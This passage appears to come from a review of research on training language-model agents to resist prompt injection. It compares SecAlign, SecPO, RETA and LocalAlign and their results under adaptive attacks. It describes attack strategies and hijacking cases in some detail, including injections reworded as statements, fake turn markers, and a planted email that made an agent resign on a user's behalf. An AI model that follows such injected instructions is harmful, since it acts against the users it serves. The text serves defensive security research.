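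Three of the four averages for trained models in these results are the same as those from the position test, where each prompt held two questions, although the paper describes these as results on single questions. The lost accuracy therefore seems to come from counting the dropped second questions again, and it isn't separate evidence about topics. To isolate the effect of topic, the researchers would need to compare subjects that the defence data covered with subjects it left out, which they did not do.

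Position is the only shortcut that this study clearly shows in trained models, and it does so for two older recipes that always placed the injection at the end. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the training data causes this shortcut. They accidentally taught Llama 3.3 70B to ignore the last instruction, and the behavior largely disappeared when they varied the injection's position. Their result also suggests that developers can remove a particular shortcut once they know about it.

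All of this concerns harmless text that resembles an attack. The shortcut account also predicts the reverse case, a security failure in which an attack resembles harmless text.

### Rewording against a trained model

He and colleagues make the prediction in June 2026 while arguing for RETA, their own training method. They describe a defence as a decision $\delta(o_t)$ about the latest observation $o_t$, equal to 1 if the defence blocks the text and 0 if it lets the text through. The decision depends on features $\phi(o_t)$ of the text, such as its wording or structure. These features belong to a separate classifier in a filter and are built into the weights in a trained model. In both cases, the attacker writes the text and so controls the features. If an injection fails, the attacker can search for a version that requests the same action with different features, and the defence never checks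 whether the action follows from what the user wanted.

One of their examples rewrites an injected command as a description of things already under way, with no imperative verbs. They present this as a way around defences trained mostly on commands. But it is an illustration, and they give no success rate for that rewording by itself.

Their main measurement, the rise in average ASR on Qwen3-4B from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, covers seven defences, and only one of them, Meta-SecAlign, changes the model's weights. The other six are filters, prompt formats and monitoring schemes. For the question of what training teaches, the relevant figures are Meta-SecAlign's own:

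| Model | Highest static ASR | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, undefended | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 9.3% | 20.0% |

Genetic Search was the most successful adaptive attack in every row. It keeps a population of candidate injections, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, and scores each new version by how far the agent went towards the attacker's task. It can try up to 200 versions on each case. Against the trained Qwen model, it succeeded several times more often than the best fixed attack, as the shortcut account predicts. But it succeeded less than half as often as it did against the undefended model, so training still gave some protection against reworded attacks.

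Each model faced only 40 adaptive cases, so 25.0% is 10 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 40%. Running static attacks on the same 40 cases, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, would show how much of the increase comes from rewording and how much from harder cases.

A search that beats a trained model shows that the model's resistance has gaps, but even a clean comparison wouldn't show that a particular cue caused them. The gaps could come from a shortcut, too little training or the limits of a model with 4 billion parameters. To show that tone was responsible, one would have to change only the tone of failed injections and measure how many then succeed.

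### An attacker that repeats itself

The obvious fix is to train on program-generated attacks instead of a few handwritten ones. He et al. tried this before designing RETA, and their results are the most direct evidence that training on a narrow set of attacks produces a narrow defence.

The researchers started with static attacks and added attacks from RL-Hammer, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. For each case, RL-Hammer writes several candidates, and the agent runs with each one. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes both the attacker's task and the user's, and 0 otherwise. Training makes RL-Hammer more likely to write injections like those that earned the reward. They rewrote the agent's compromised runs as examples of safe behaviour and trained Qwen3-4B on them.

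RL-Hammer was rewarded for successful attacks but not for varied ones. Once it found wording that worked, each update made similar wording more likely and other wording less likely. Its attacks ended up concentrated on two templates, one that presents the attacker's task as an important message and one that uses knowledge of the agent's tools.

He and colleagues tested the retrained model on five families of static attack that they describe as held out. On one of them, taken from the InjecAgent benchmark, ASR was 25.7% for the undefended model and 30.7% for the retrained one, so training on more attacks left the agent slightly more vulnerable to this family. The rise is 21 more successes in 420 cases, and another training run might not reproduce it. Still, if the training had taught the model who has authority over it, ASR should have fallen.

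Training appears to have failed only partly, since ASR averaged over all five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Genetic Search also succeeded on fewer of the 40 selected cases, 16 compared with 23 against the undefended model.

The average may overstate the method's effect on unseen attacks, because two of the five held-out families are the templates that RL-Hammer settled on. No one put those two families into the training set by hand, but RL-Hammer in effect did. Before training, they had ASRs of 27.4% and 41.9%, a total of 69.3 percentage points. The combined fall across all five families was 68.5 points (five times the fall in the average). If training had eliminated both familiar templates, that alone would account for the whole improvement, and the other three families would be about where they started. The averages can't show whether this happened, but they are compatible with no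 transfer to the three families that were absent from training.

In a second experiment, he and colleagues split a run of RL-Hammer into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each one, and scored from 0 to 1 how well a fixed list of known strategies explained those attacks. The score rose from 0.797 in the first phase to 0.860 in the last, so the attacks were becoming less original. ASR on ChatInject, another held-out family, which imitates the markers that separate turns of a conversation, rose from 20% for the first phase's defender to 25% for the last's. Five phases of one run can't establish a cause, but the results are consistent with the idea that successful attacks are poor training material when they all succeed in the same way. To address this, RETA rewards the attacking model for variety as well as success.

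### Counting refusals

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, make a more drastic claim, which is that defence training can leave a model less secure than before. Both of them also worked on the study of harmless exam questions, so the two papers aren't fully independent. In this one, they collected 289 attack prompts in three categories. Social engineering wraps a request in an innocent-sounding purpose, obfuscation encodes it so that no telltale words are visible, and instruction override hides a command inside an ordinary task. The table shows how often each version of Llama 3 8B failed to refuse:

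| Model | Social engineering | Obfuscation | Instruction override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| StruQ | 78% | 86% | 68% |
| SecAlign | 73% | 81% | 75% |

After training, Llama was between three and six times as likely to let an attack through, but this is partly a result of how Li and Zhao selected the attacks. They ran 1,000 prompts on six models and kept 160 attacks that an undefended model refused and a defended one complied with, plus 129 that got past several defended models. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. On Mistral, the undefended model refused only 12.8% of the same attacks, and the StruQ version refused slightly more, at 18.0%.

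The differences between categories should be more informative, because the shortcut account predicts a pattern. If the trained models rely on trigger words, they should catch instruction overrides, which are full of them, far more often than encoded requests, which contain none. StruQ shows some of this pattern, letting through 68% of the overrides and 86% of the encoded requests. SecAlign hardly shows it. It let through 75% of the overrides and 73% of the social engineering, and its rates vary no more across the three categories than the undefended model's.

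A larger problem is that Li and Zhao count an attack as stopped only if the model refuses. StruQ and the original SecAlign train a model to ignore the injection and carry on with the user's task, and neither trains it to refuse the user's requests. Several of the prompts are also closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injections. In one, the user asks the model to delete an account and claims that this is part of a software test. If Dana typed that request herself, it would arrive in the channel that these defences teach the model to trust, and a model that complied would be doing what its training rewarded. Complying may well be dangerous, but it is weak evidence that a stranger's email could have the same effect.

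Li and Zhao's training also seems to have differed from the published SecAlign recipe. In the original, the preferred answer completes the legitimate task. In the example they give from their own training data, the preferred answer is a refusal that points out the attack. A model trained on many such replies would probably refuse too much, whatever it had learned about cues.

They also tested Meta's own release of Meta-SecAlign on a different set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. When the attacks were in the untrusted channel, those telling the model to drop its restrictions got through 2.8% of the time, and plain requests for something harmful got through 53.4% of the time. One would expect this kind of gap from a model that recognises the language of an attack better than its purpose. However, the trusted message in this test told the model to process the request that followed. That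 gave the request some authority, so compliance isn't clearly a failure to resist injection. The test also can't show how much of the gap existed before training without matching figures by category for the undefended model.

The set's 61 harmless passages better support the shortcut view. They are extracts from technical documentation that use words such as "bypass" or "ignore" innocently, and the undefended Llama refused none of them. The StruQ version refused 43, at about the same rate whether or not the passage was about security. The SecAlign version refused 1 of the 30 passages on general topics and 14 of the 31 on security. The SecAlign version of Mistral showed the same pattern, refusing 2 of 30 and 20 of 31. Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign had taught the models to react to a trigger word combined with a security topic. They chose the passages to provoke false refusals, so the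 rates mean little by themselves. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because both contained trigger words and only the topic differed.

### Whether a hijacked agent registers the conflict

If training attaches new behaviour to surface cues, one reason may be that models already use such cues to identify who is speaking, as experiments on role confusion by Ye and colleagues suggest. A model that infers the source of a text from its style can easily fit a set of stylistically similar attacks by learning to distrust that style, without changing its other behaviour. This explanation is an inference, since Ye and colleagues did not test a model before and after defensive training.

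The shortcut account would be less convincing if hijacked agents could already detect the injection, because training would then only need to connect that information to their actions. He and colleagues report signs of this among RETA's remaining failures. In some runs, the agent wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. They don't say how often this happened. They suggest that it survived training because the reward depended on the outcome of the whole run and didn't check whether each action followed from the reasoning just before it.

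Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, looked for such signs more systematically. They ran nine open models, none with defensive training, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with four types of injection and 576 attacked cases per model. Attackers succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases. In at least 89% of successful attacks on each model, the agent called the attacker's tool at the very next step. The researchers also searched the agents' written reasoning for words of doubt or refusal, such as "suspicious", and found them in only 4% to 9% of successful attacks.

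The evidence from the models' probabilities is slightly different. Zhu and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of its next token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. In the three models they plot, hijacked and normal runs began with similar entropy, but it rose as the hijacked runs went on. The data don't establish that this rise is a "latent hesitation", as the researchers call it, because hijacked runs also lasted longer and contained stranger text. Either could raise entropy without any conflict between the user's goal and the attacker's.

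They then trained a probe on each model's activations to separate hijacked runs from aligned ones. The probe caught between 86% and 100% of the hijacked runs, depending on the model, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the aligned runs. It worked best at the point where the tool's result enters the context. In Qwen3-14B, for example, it caught 97% of hijacked runs there and only 53% at the later point where the model commits to a tool call.

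So the activations do differ between the two sorts of run, but the difference may not be recognition of an attack. Three of the nine models were hijacked in every case, so their aligned runs presumably contained no attack, rather than one the agent resisted. For those models, the probe could succeed just by detecting injected text. Its better results at the point where that text arrives also fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues report no test on a type of attack missing from the probe's training data, so the probe itself may have learned a surface cue.

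A more precise experiment would train the probe on injections written as commands and test it on the same requests reworded as statements. If the probe still detected them, the models would be representing something more general than tone, and the shortcut would come from how training uses that information.

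## The view that stronger and more varied training closes the gap

A model can learn to resist attacks by relying on their position or tone only if its training examples allow it. Some researchers therefore blame the earlier training recipes rather than training itself. They argue that these recipes used weak attacks and a loss that held the model back, and that developers can fix both. Chen, Peng and colleagues make the fullest case in *SecPO* (October 2026). Its lead author also led the work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, so the methods it criticises are largely that researcher's own. Similarly, He and colleagues found that narrow training attacks produce a narrow defence, so they designed RETA to train on a wider range of attacks.

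### A better standard of comparison

Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the undefended model on the same injected input. In the omelette example, the input is the word "Omelette" with a question about yoga attached, so the frozen copy tends to answer the question. Chen and colleagues argue that a model learning to resist injections should not have to stay close to a model that tends to follow them.

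Their argument starts from a known result about DPO. Under idealised conditions, minimising its loss produces the same model as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{inj}}, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the injected input, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{undef}}$ the undefended model. The first term rewards safe answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers normally use such a penalty to preserve a model's general skills while it learns a new preference. But on an injected input, the undefended model often does what the attacker wants, so the penalty pushes the new model towards doing the same.

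Chen and colleagues then describe an ideal model, which they call an oracle. It has to meet two requirements:

$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Under the first, an injection makes no difference to the answer. Under the second, the ideal model behaves exactly like the undefended one when there is no attack. Together they give

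$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has such a model, but the developer can easily compute the right-hand side during training, because they made the injected input by adding text to a clean one and still have the original. For example, the ideal response to "Omelette" plus a question about yoga is whatever the undefended model writes in response to "Omelette" alone.

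The SecPO loss is the DPO loss with this standard in place of the old one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta'(y_w) - \Delta'(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta'(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

As before, $y_w$ is the good answer and $y_l$ is the one the attacker wants. The only change is that the frozen model now receives $x_{\text{clean}}$ instead of $x_{\text{inj}}$.

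Under this ideal, a summary of Dana's inbox would leave out the stranger's demand for £400 if that demand counts as the injection, although Dana would probably want to hear about it. Chen and colleagues distinguish between disregarding injected text, treating it as information without obeying it, and following it when the user's request calls for that. They train only for the first and describe the last, which Dana's printing job requires, as an open problem.

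### What the new loss does to each example

The practical effect is on how hard training pushes on each example. Let $m_{\text{DPO}}$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the old loss. It starts at 0 and grows as the model comes to favour the good answer. The same quantity in the new loss is $m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta\Delta_{\text{undef}}$, where

$$\Delta_{\text{undef}} = g(x_{\text{inj}}) - g(x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad g(x) = \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{undef}}(y_w \mid x)$$

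Here $g(x)$ is how strongly the undefended model leans towards the attacker's answer when it reads $x$, so $\Delta_{\text{undef}}$ measures how far the injection moved it in that direction. On any one example, both losses push the weights in the same direction, but SecPO's push is stronger or weaker by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\exp(m_{\text{DPO}})}{1+\exp(m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta\Delta_{\text{undef}})}$$

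Suppose $\beta\Delta_{\text{undef}}$ is 10. Since $\beta$ is 0.1, $\Delta_{\text{undef}}$ is then 100, which is a huge shift in the odds. But these are probabilities of whole answers, which can run to hundreds of tokens, and small differences at each token add up. The table shows the push at two points in training, as a share of its maximum:

| $m_{\text{DPO}}$ | DPO's push | SecPO's push | Ratio |
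|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | about 2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 | about 148 |

The ratio rises because DPO's training signal has almost vanished by the second row. Under DPO, the example counts as nearly solved because the model has improved a lot on its hijacked starting point. SecPO measures the model against the clean answer instead, and by that measure the model is only halfway there, so SecPO's training signal is still almost at full strength.

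If the injection had no effect on the undefended model, $\Delta_{\text{undef}}$ is 0 and the SecPO and DPO losses behave identically. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that worked. A higher learning rate would not have this effect, because it would scale up the update from every example equally. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each loss on the same data in the same order, DPO lowered the log-probability of the attacker's answers to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

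I find this account of the push more convincing than the one about the penalty. The known result about DPO assumes that people comparing two answers usually, but not always, prefer the better one. In this training data the good answer always wins, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not establish that such pairs fit the assumption. When the same answer always wins, either loss can always fall further as the gap between the answers widens, so DPO doesn't hold the model at a fixed distance from the insecure reference. Instead, its pressure on the examples that matter fades too early.

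### Attacking the model while it trains

The second repair is to the attacks. Meta-SecAlign builds its injections from fixed templates before training starts. Adversarial training instead looks for injections that work against the model in its current state, trains on them, and then looks again. Chen and colleagues use a search method called PAIR:

1. They place the injected task in eight opening templates, which include claims of authority, urgency and role play.
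2. The model in training answers each version.
3. A second language model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it went towards the injected task, and suggests improvements.
4. A third model rewrites the injections using that feedback, and the process repeats for 30 rounds.

The highest-scoring of the 240 attempts replaces the original injection in the training example, even if that attempt failed. In the later part of training, most of these top-scoring attempts did fail. Against the SecPO model, the search rarely found an effective injection after step 30 of about 75.

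They ran the full procedure only on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on injections saved from the Llama run, so the search for injections never targeted Qwen.

### How much each repair contributes

To separate the two repairs, Chen and colleagues first gave Meta-SecAlign the stronger attacks and then changed the loss as well. They tested the models on 1,024 tasks from SEP with three adaptive attacks. Genetic Search and TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, could make up to 800 attempts per task. PISmith, an attacker that they trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model, had 10. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded:

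| Model | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger attacks | With SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic Search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic Search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

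The most successful attack against the Qwen version of Meta-SecAlign worked on 94.0% of tasks, and the most successful against the SecPO version worked on 13.3%. Static attacks succeeded on only 2.9% of SEP tasks against the same Meta-SecAlign model, so they had given little sign of the problem. The Meta-SecAlign paper reports 6.4%, probably because it counted any answer that contained the word that signaled a successful injection. Chen and colleagues also required nine verdicts from language models to agree that the model had carried out the injected task, because a word such as "cat" can appear inside "indicate".

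Training on the stronger attacks reduced ASR by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Against Genetic Search, training on the stronger attacks helped Qwen much less than Llama, possibly because the search had never targeted Qwen. The new loss closed most of the gap between the two models.

The table has no column for the new loss with the old attacks, so it doesn't show the effect of the loss alone under these attacks. A smaller test on the adversarially trained Llama had mixed results. When attackers could use the model's internals, the new loss lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but a simpler attack's success rate rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%.

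There is better evidence that stronger attacks help regardless of the training loss. Chen and colleagues changed only the injections in the training set of SecOPD, a separate method for models that reason before answering. Genetic Search's success rate on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. The two methods share authors, but the comparison isolates the effect of the attacks well.

### From omelettes to agents

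The SecPO training data contains no agent tasks, so AgentDojo is a harder test. Chen and colleagues ran Genetic Search on 80 of its cases, making up to 800 attempts on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, wrote the attacks. At least one attempt succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B (an ASR@800 of 81.3%), 63 against Meta-SecAlign (78.8%) and 7 against SecPO (8.8%). In this test, Meta-SecAlign had almost no effect against an attacker allowed this many attempts. With only 80 cases, SecPO's true rate could plausibly be between 3.6% and 17.2%, but even the top of that range is far below the other two rates.

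Successful attacks also took more attempts, averaging 109 against Meta-SecAlign and 227 against SecPO, and their average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The average of 227 is based on seven attacks. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on a model trained on the stronger attacks with the old loss, so it's unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement on agent tasks.

They also tested SecPO on 1,838 cases from DTaP, a newer benchmark with strong fixed attacks. SecPO's ASR was 7.6%, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 50.8% for the undefended model. In 481 of these cases, the injection was closely related to the user's request. For example, the user asked the agent to diagnose a patient, and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A model that had only learned to ignore off-topic requests would fail on such cases. SecPO's ASR on them rose to 12.3%, while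 Meta-SecAlign's was 55.1%. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that training can teach only shortcuts. SecPO's resistance also extended to commands written into images.

The attacks that still worked mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and according to a project file, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra program. The agent repaired the environment and ran the program. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. A similar attack on Dana's assistant would be a note with the claim that it can't complete the summary until it settles an invoice.

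Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to rely more on misleading information, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the wrong package. They say training against this is harder because the right behaviour is harder to specify, and people fall for it too.

### Checking the action against the task

SecPO changes the loss and the training attacks but doesn't teach the model a particular way to resist them. RETA, from He and colleagues, also trains the agent to reason in writing, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's task. They chose this check because an attacker can reword an email endlessly but can't change what the user asked for.

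A judge model checks whether the agent's reasoning identifies anything in the latest observation that tries to redirect the agent, and whether it can justify the next tool calls from the user's task alone. Dana asked for a summary, which doesn't justify a payment, however the stranger words the request.

They first added this reasoning to the defender they had trained with RL-Hammer's attacks. Average ASR on the held-out static attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, and Genetic Search succeeded in 11 of 40 cases, down from 16.

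The 4.19% may be unreliable, because the paper's later comparison reports exactly the same static ASR and utility under attack for a different version of the defender. Each figure covers 2,100 runs, so an exact match on both is unlikely, and one pair may be a copying error. The adaptive results for the two versions differ, so the smaller improvement against Genetic Search is safer evidence that reasoning helps.

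This kind of reasoning also helps least when the attacker's action resembles the user's task, as when Dana asks the assistant to pay every invoice she has approved.

### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

RETA's other repair addresses RL-Hammer's tendency to repeat attacks that had already worked. The method trains a new attacking model that earns one reward for a successful injection and another for an unfamiliar strategy. RETA judges unfamiliarity by comparing descriptions of strategies rather than wording, because a paraphrase uses the same strategy in new words.

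For each injection, a language model writes a short description of how it presents the attacker's task. Another model turns that description into a vector $x$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. RETA keeps a dictionary of 32 basic strategies in the same form, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and looks for a few of them that together come close to the new one:

$$\min_z \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Vz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

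The weights $z$ set how much of each basic strategy goes into the mixture. The first term shrinks as the mixture gets closer to $x$, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero, so the mixture uses only a few strategies. One dictionary entry covers injections in which the attacker pretends the current task is over and then gives new instructions. Another covers injections in which the attacker disguises their goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

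A judge model reads the strategies with the largest weights and scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain the new injection. If the score is $s$, the reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}$$

An injection that the dictionary explains completely scores 5 and earns nothing for variety, while one that scores 2 earns 0.75. He and colleagues archive successful injections that score 1 or 2 and rebuild the dictionary from that archive every 50 training steps, so a strategy that was new in one period earns less for variety in the next.

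To test this, they repeated their five-phase experiment with the variety reward added:

| | Known strategies explain attacks, first to last phase | ASR on ChatInject, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the variety reward | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| With the variety reward | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

The reward clearly made the attacks more original, but its benefit to the defender is less clear. With the reward, the rate fell from 50% to 20%, but the run without it started at 20%, and the two runs finished only 5 points apart. He and colleagues don't explain why the first defender trained with the reward did so badly. Because there was only one run of each kind, I would treat this as no more than a promising sign.

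### RETA under adaptive attack

The full method then trains the defender by reinforcement learning on whole runs. The agent earns one reward if it doesn't carry out the attacker's task, another if it completes the user's, and a smaller one for its reasoning. An agent that refused everything would earn only part of the total reward. The training tasks come from AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life settings, and the tests come from four other settings in AgentDojo.

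He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks on 40 cases for each model, which makes 240 attacked cases per defence:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, average ASR | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign, average ASR | 12.5% | 5.00% |
| RETA, average ASR | 2.92% | 3.75% |
| RETA, most successful attack | 7.50% | 5.00% |

On Qwen, 30 attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against RETA. On Llama, the numbers were 12 and 9, too close to show a difference between the two defences.

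Tests with parts of the method removed support both repairs, at least on Qwen. Genetic Search succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases when the defender trained by reinforcement learning on static attacks only. Training with the new attacker's injections reduced this to 7, and adding the reasoning and the separate rewards reduced it to 3. Because the reasoning and the rewards were added together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

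The way He and colleagues chose the 40 cases may favour RETA. They picked cases in which at least one of six simple static attacks had worked on the undefended model, and RETA's attacker began its training from the same six attacks. Cases vulnerable only to other strategies would be a stricter test.

RETA's worst result, 7.5%, is hard to compare with SecPO's 8.8% because He and colleagues tested RETA on much smaller models and allowed Genetic Search at most 200 attempts per case, while Chen and colleagues allowed 800 for SecPO. Both studies also tested Meta-SecAlign, and its results show how much the test matters. Genetic Search broke it in 25.0% of cases on Qwen3-4B in He and colleagues' study and in 78.8% on Qwen3.6-27B in Chen and colleagues' study. RETA might well do worse under the longer attack too.

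### Other things that training can vary

Other researchers keep the injections simple and change the injected task. Meta-SecAlign takes this task from an unrelated example, so the attacker's answer is usually nothing like the right one. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a model that must answer "true" or "false" when asked whether a forecast is sunny. In training like Meta-SecAlign's, the injected task might be a multiplication with the answer 98. The model can easily learn to avoid 98 without learning whose question it should answer.

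LocalAlign uses a language model to write injections whose honest answers are close to the correct one but wrong. In the forecast example, the injected question is whether it will rain, and the answer is "false" when the correct one is "true". The two answers now have the same form and subject, so the model being trained has to attend to which question came from the user. Generating each injection takes one language model call. Training starts from a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign and gives more weight to examples whose two answers are closest.

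Gong and colleagues report that, on a set of questions about research papers, handwritten attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against LocalAlign, compared with 45.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The success rate of attacks modified to target the defence fell from 56.0% to 9.0%. They tested two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their strongest attack was GCG. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well LocalAlign would resist an attacker with 800 attempts and a capable model to write them.

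They chose this approach partly because they considered it impractical to search for better attack wording during training. They estimated that a search testing replacement tokens one step at a time would take over 10,000 times as much computing time. Chen and colleagues avoided most of that time by having a language model rewrite whole injections and running many searches in parallel. The two repairs could be combined by starting a search like SecPO's from LocalAlign's injections.

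Training can also target the model's internal state. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested activation consistency training, which penalises differences between the model's internal activations on a clean prompt and on a copy with manipulative text added. SecPO's ideal model gives the same answers with and without an injection, and this method aims to make the activations match too. That comes closer to hardening a belief than any loss based on answers alone. But a simpler method that trained only on answers did better against jailbreaks, and they did not try either method on indirect injections.

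Some defences change the network to track the source of a text more reliably. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned signal to every token that marks whether it came from the developer, the user or the data. This addresses the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues point out that developers could combine such a network with SecPO.

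| Method | What it changes | Source of the training attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SecPO | The standard in the loss, and the strength of the attacks | A search against the latest model, or saved results from one |
| RETA | The agent's reasoning, and the range of attack strategies | An attacking model trained against the undefended agent |
| LocalAlign | The answer that the injection asks for | One call to a language model per example |
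| Activation consistency training | The model's internal activations | Manipulative text added to clean prompts |
| Segment embeddings | The way the network marks where text came from | No particular source |

### Was SecPO the first?

Chen and colleagues write that nobody had previously reported success in defending against prompt injection with adversarial training, but they don't mention RETA, which came out four months earlier and also reported success after training on generated attacks. They do mention ARLAS, which trained an attacker and a defender together and, by their account, improved security on AgentDojo by only about 1%. That result is a warning that training on generated attacks doesn't guarantee a robust model.

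Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training as attacking the latest version of the model at every step. RETA doesn't meet that definition, because its attacker works only against the undefended model. But neither does the Qwen model behind SecPO's 8.8%, because its injections came from an earlier run against Llama. If that Qwen model counts as adversarially trained, RETA's model should too. OpenAI's 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy also trained a model on injections from a second model rewarded for confusing it. SecPO's claim to be first is reasonable for its Llama model and its published recipe for attacking each new version, but not for training on generated attacks in general.

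### Attack and retrain as a routine

Companies that sell agents can repeat the process for as long as the product exists. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this cycle for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which could try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before committing to it. When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent's model against it, strengthened the safeguards around the model, and released an update.

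In one attack from this process, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the updated agent noticed the injection instead.

This is evidence that a large developer thinks retraining is worth the effort, but a worked example can't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI also compares prompt injection to scams and expects nobody will ever fully solve it. In this version of the view, each round of training closes the gaps the last round of attacks exposed, and the developer tries to find new gaps before criminals do.

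Chen and colleagues note that recipes used at this scale remain proprietary, including the one in *GPT-Red* (2026), a later OpenAI paper on automated attacks. They tested one of the resulting products, GPT-5.5, from the outside with the same 800-attempt search on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded in 9 of the 80 cases, an ASR of 11.3%. A large developer can therefore reach a low ASR, but Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as using several defences at once, so retraining may account for only part of the result.

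### How new the test attacks were

All of these results depend on how different the test attacks were from the training attacks. SecPO used attacks from PAIR for training, and Genetic Search and TAP for testing. The three searches are organised differently, but in each one a language model rewrites failed injections using a judge's scores. A defence could therefore learn patterns common to injections written by language models, just as an earlier defender learned RL-Hammer's templates.

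PISmith is a better check because it is trained with reinforcement learning, and SecPO reduced its success rate even more than it did for the other two. But PISmith had only 10 attempts per task, and it was trained on a separate set of 100 examples. Three of RETA's six attackers are search methods, and the other three are trained with reinforcement learning, though two of those three had only 80 attempts to learn from. None of the adaptive tests of SecPO or RETA included human attackers, who might find strategies that the programs never try.

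The defended models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning for the main SecPO tests. Each team evaluated its own method, and people who worked on both SecPO and Meta-SecAlign compared the two. Chen and colleagues have released the SecPO models, the training data and their version of Genetic Search. They estimate that another team could repeat the 80-case attack for under $200.

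## The view that a trained model cannot be the security boundary

Some researchers argue that a trained model should never be the last barrier between an attacker and a payment, because training leaves some failures and an attacker who arrives after the developer has finished can search for them. Even SecPO's agent lost 7 of 80 cases to an attacker with up to 800 attempts at each, and a thief who wants Dana's £400 needs only one email to work. These researchers would accept that a stranger's email will sometimes fool the model, and have ordinary software limit what the agent can do when that happens.

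### From one attempt to 800

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past a defence, an attacker who makes 800 independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can afford that many.

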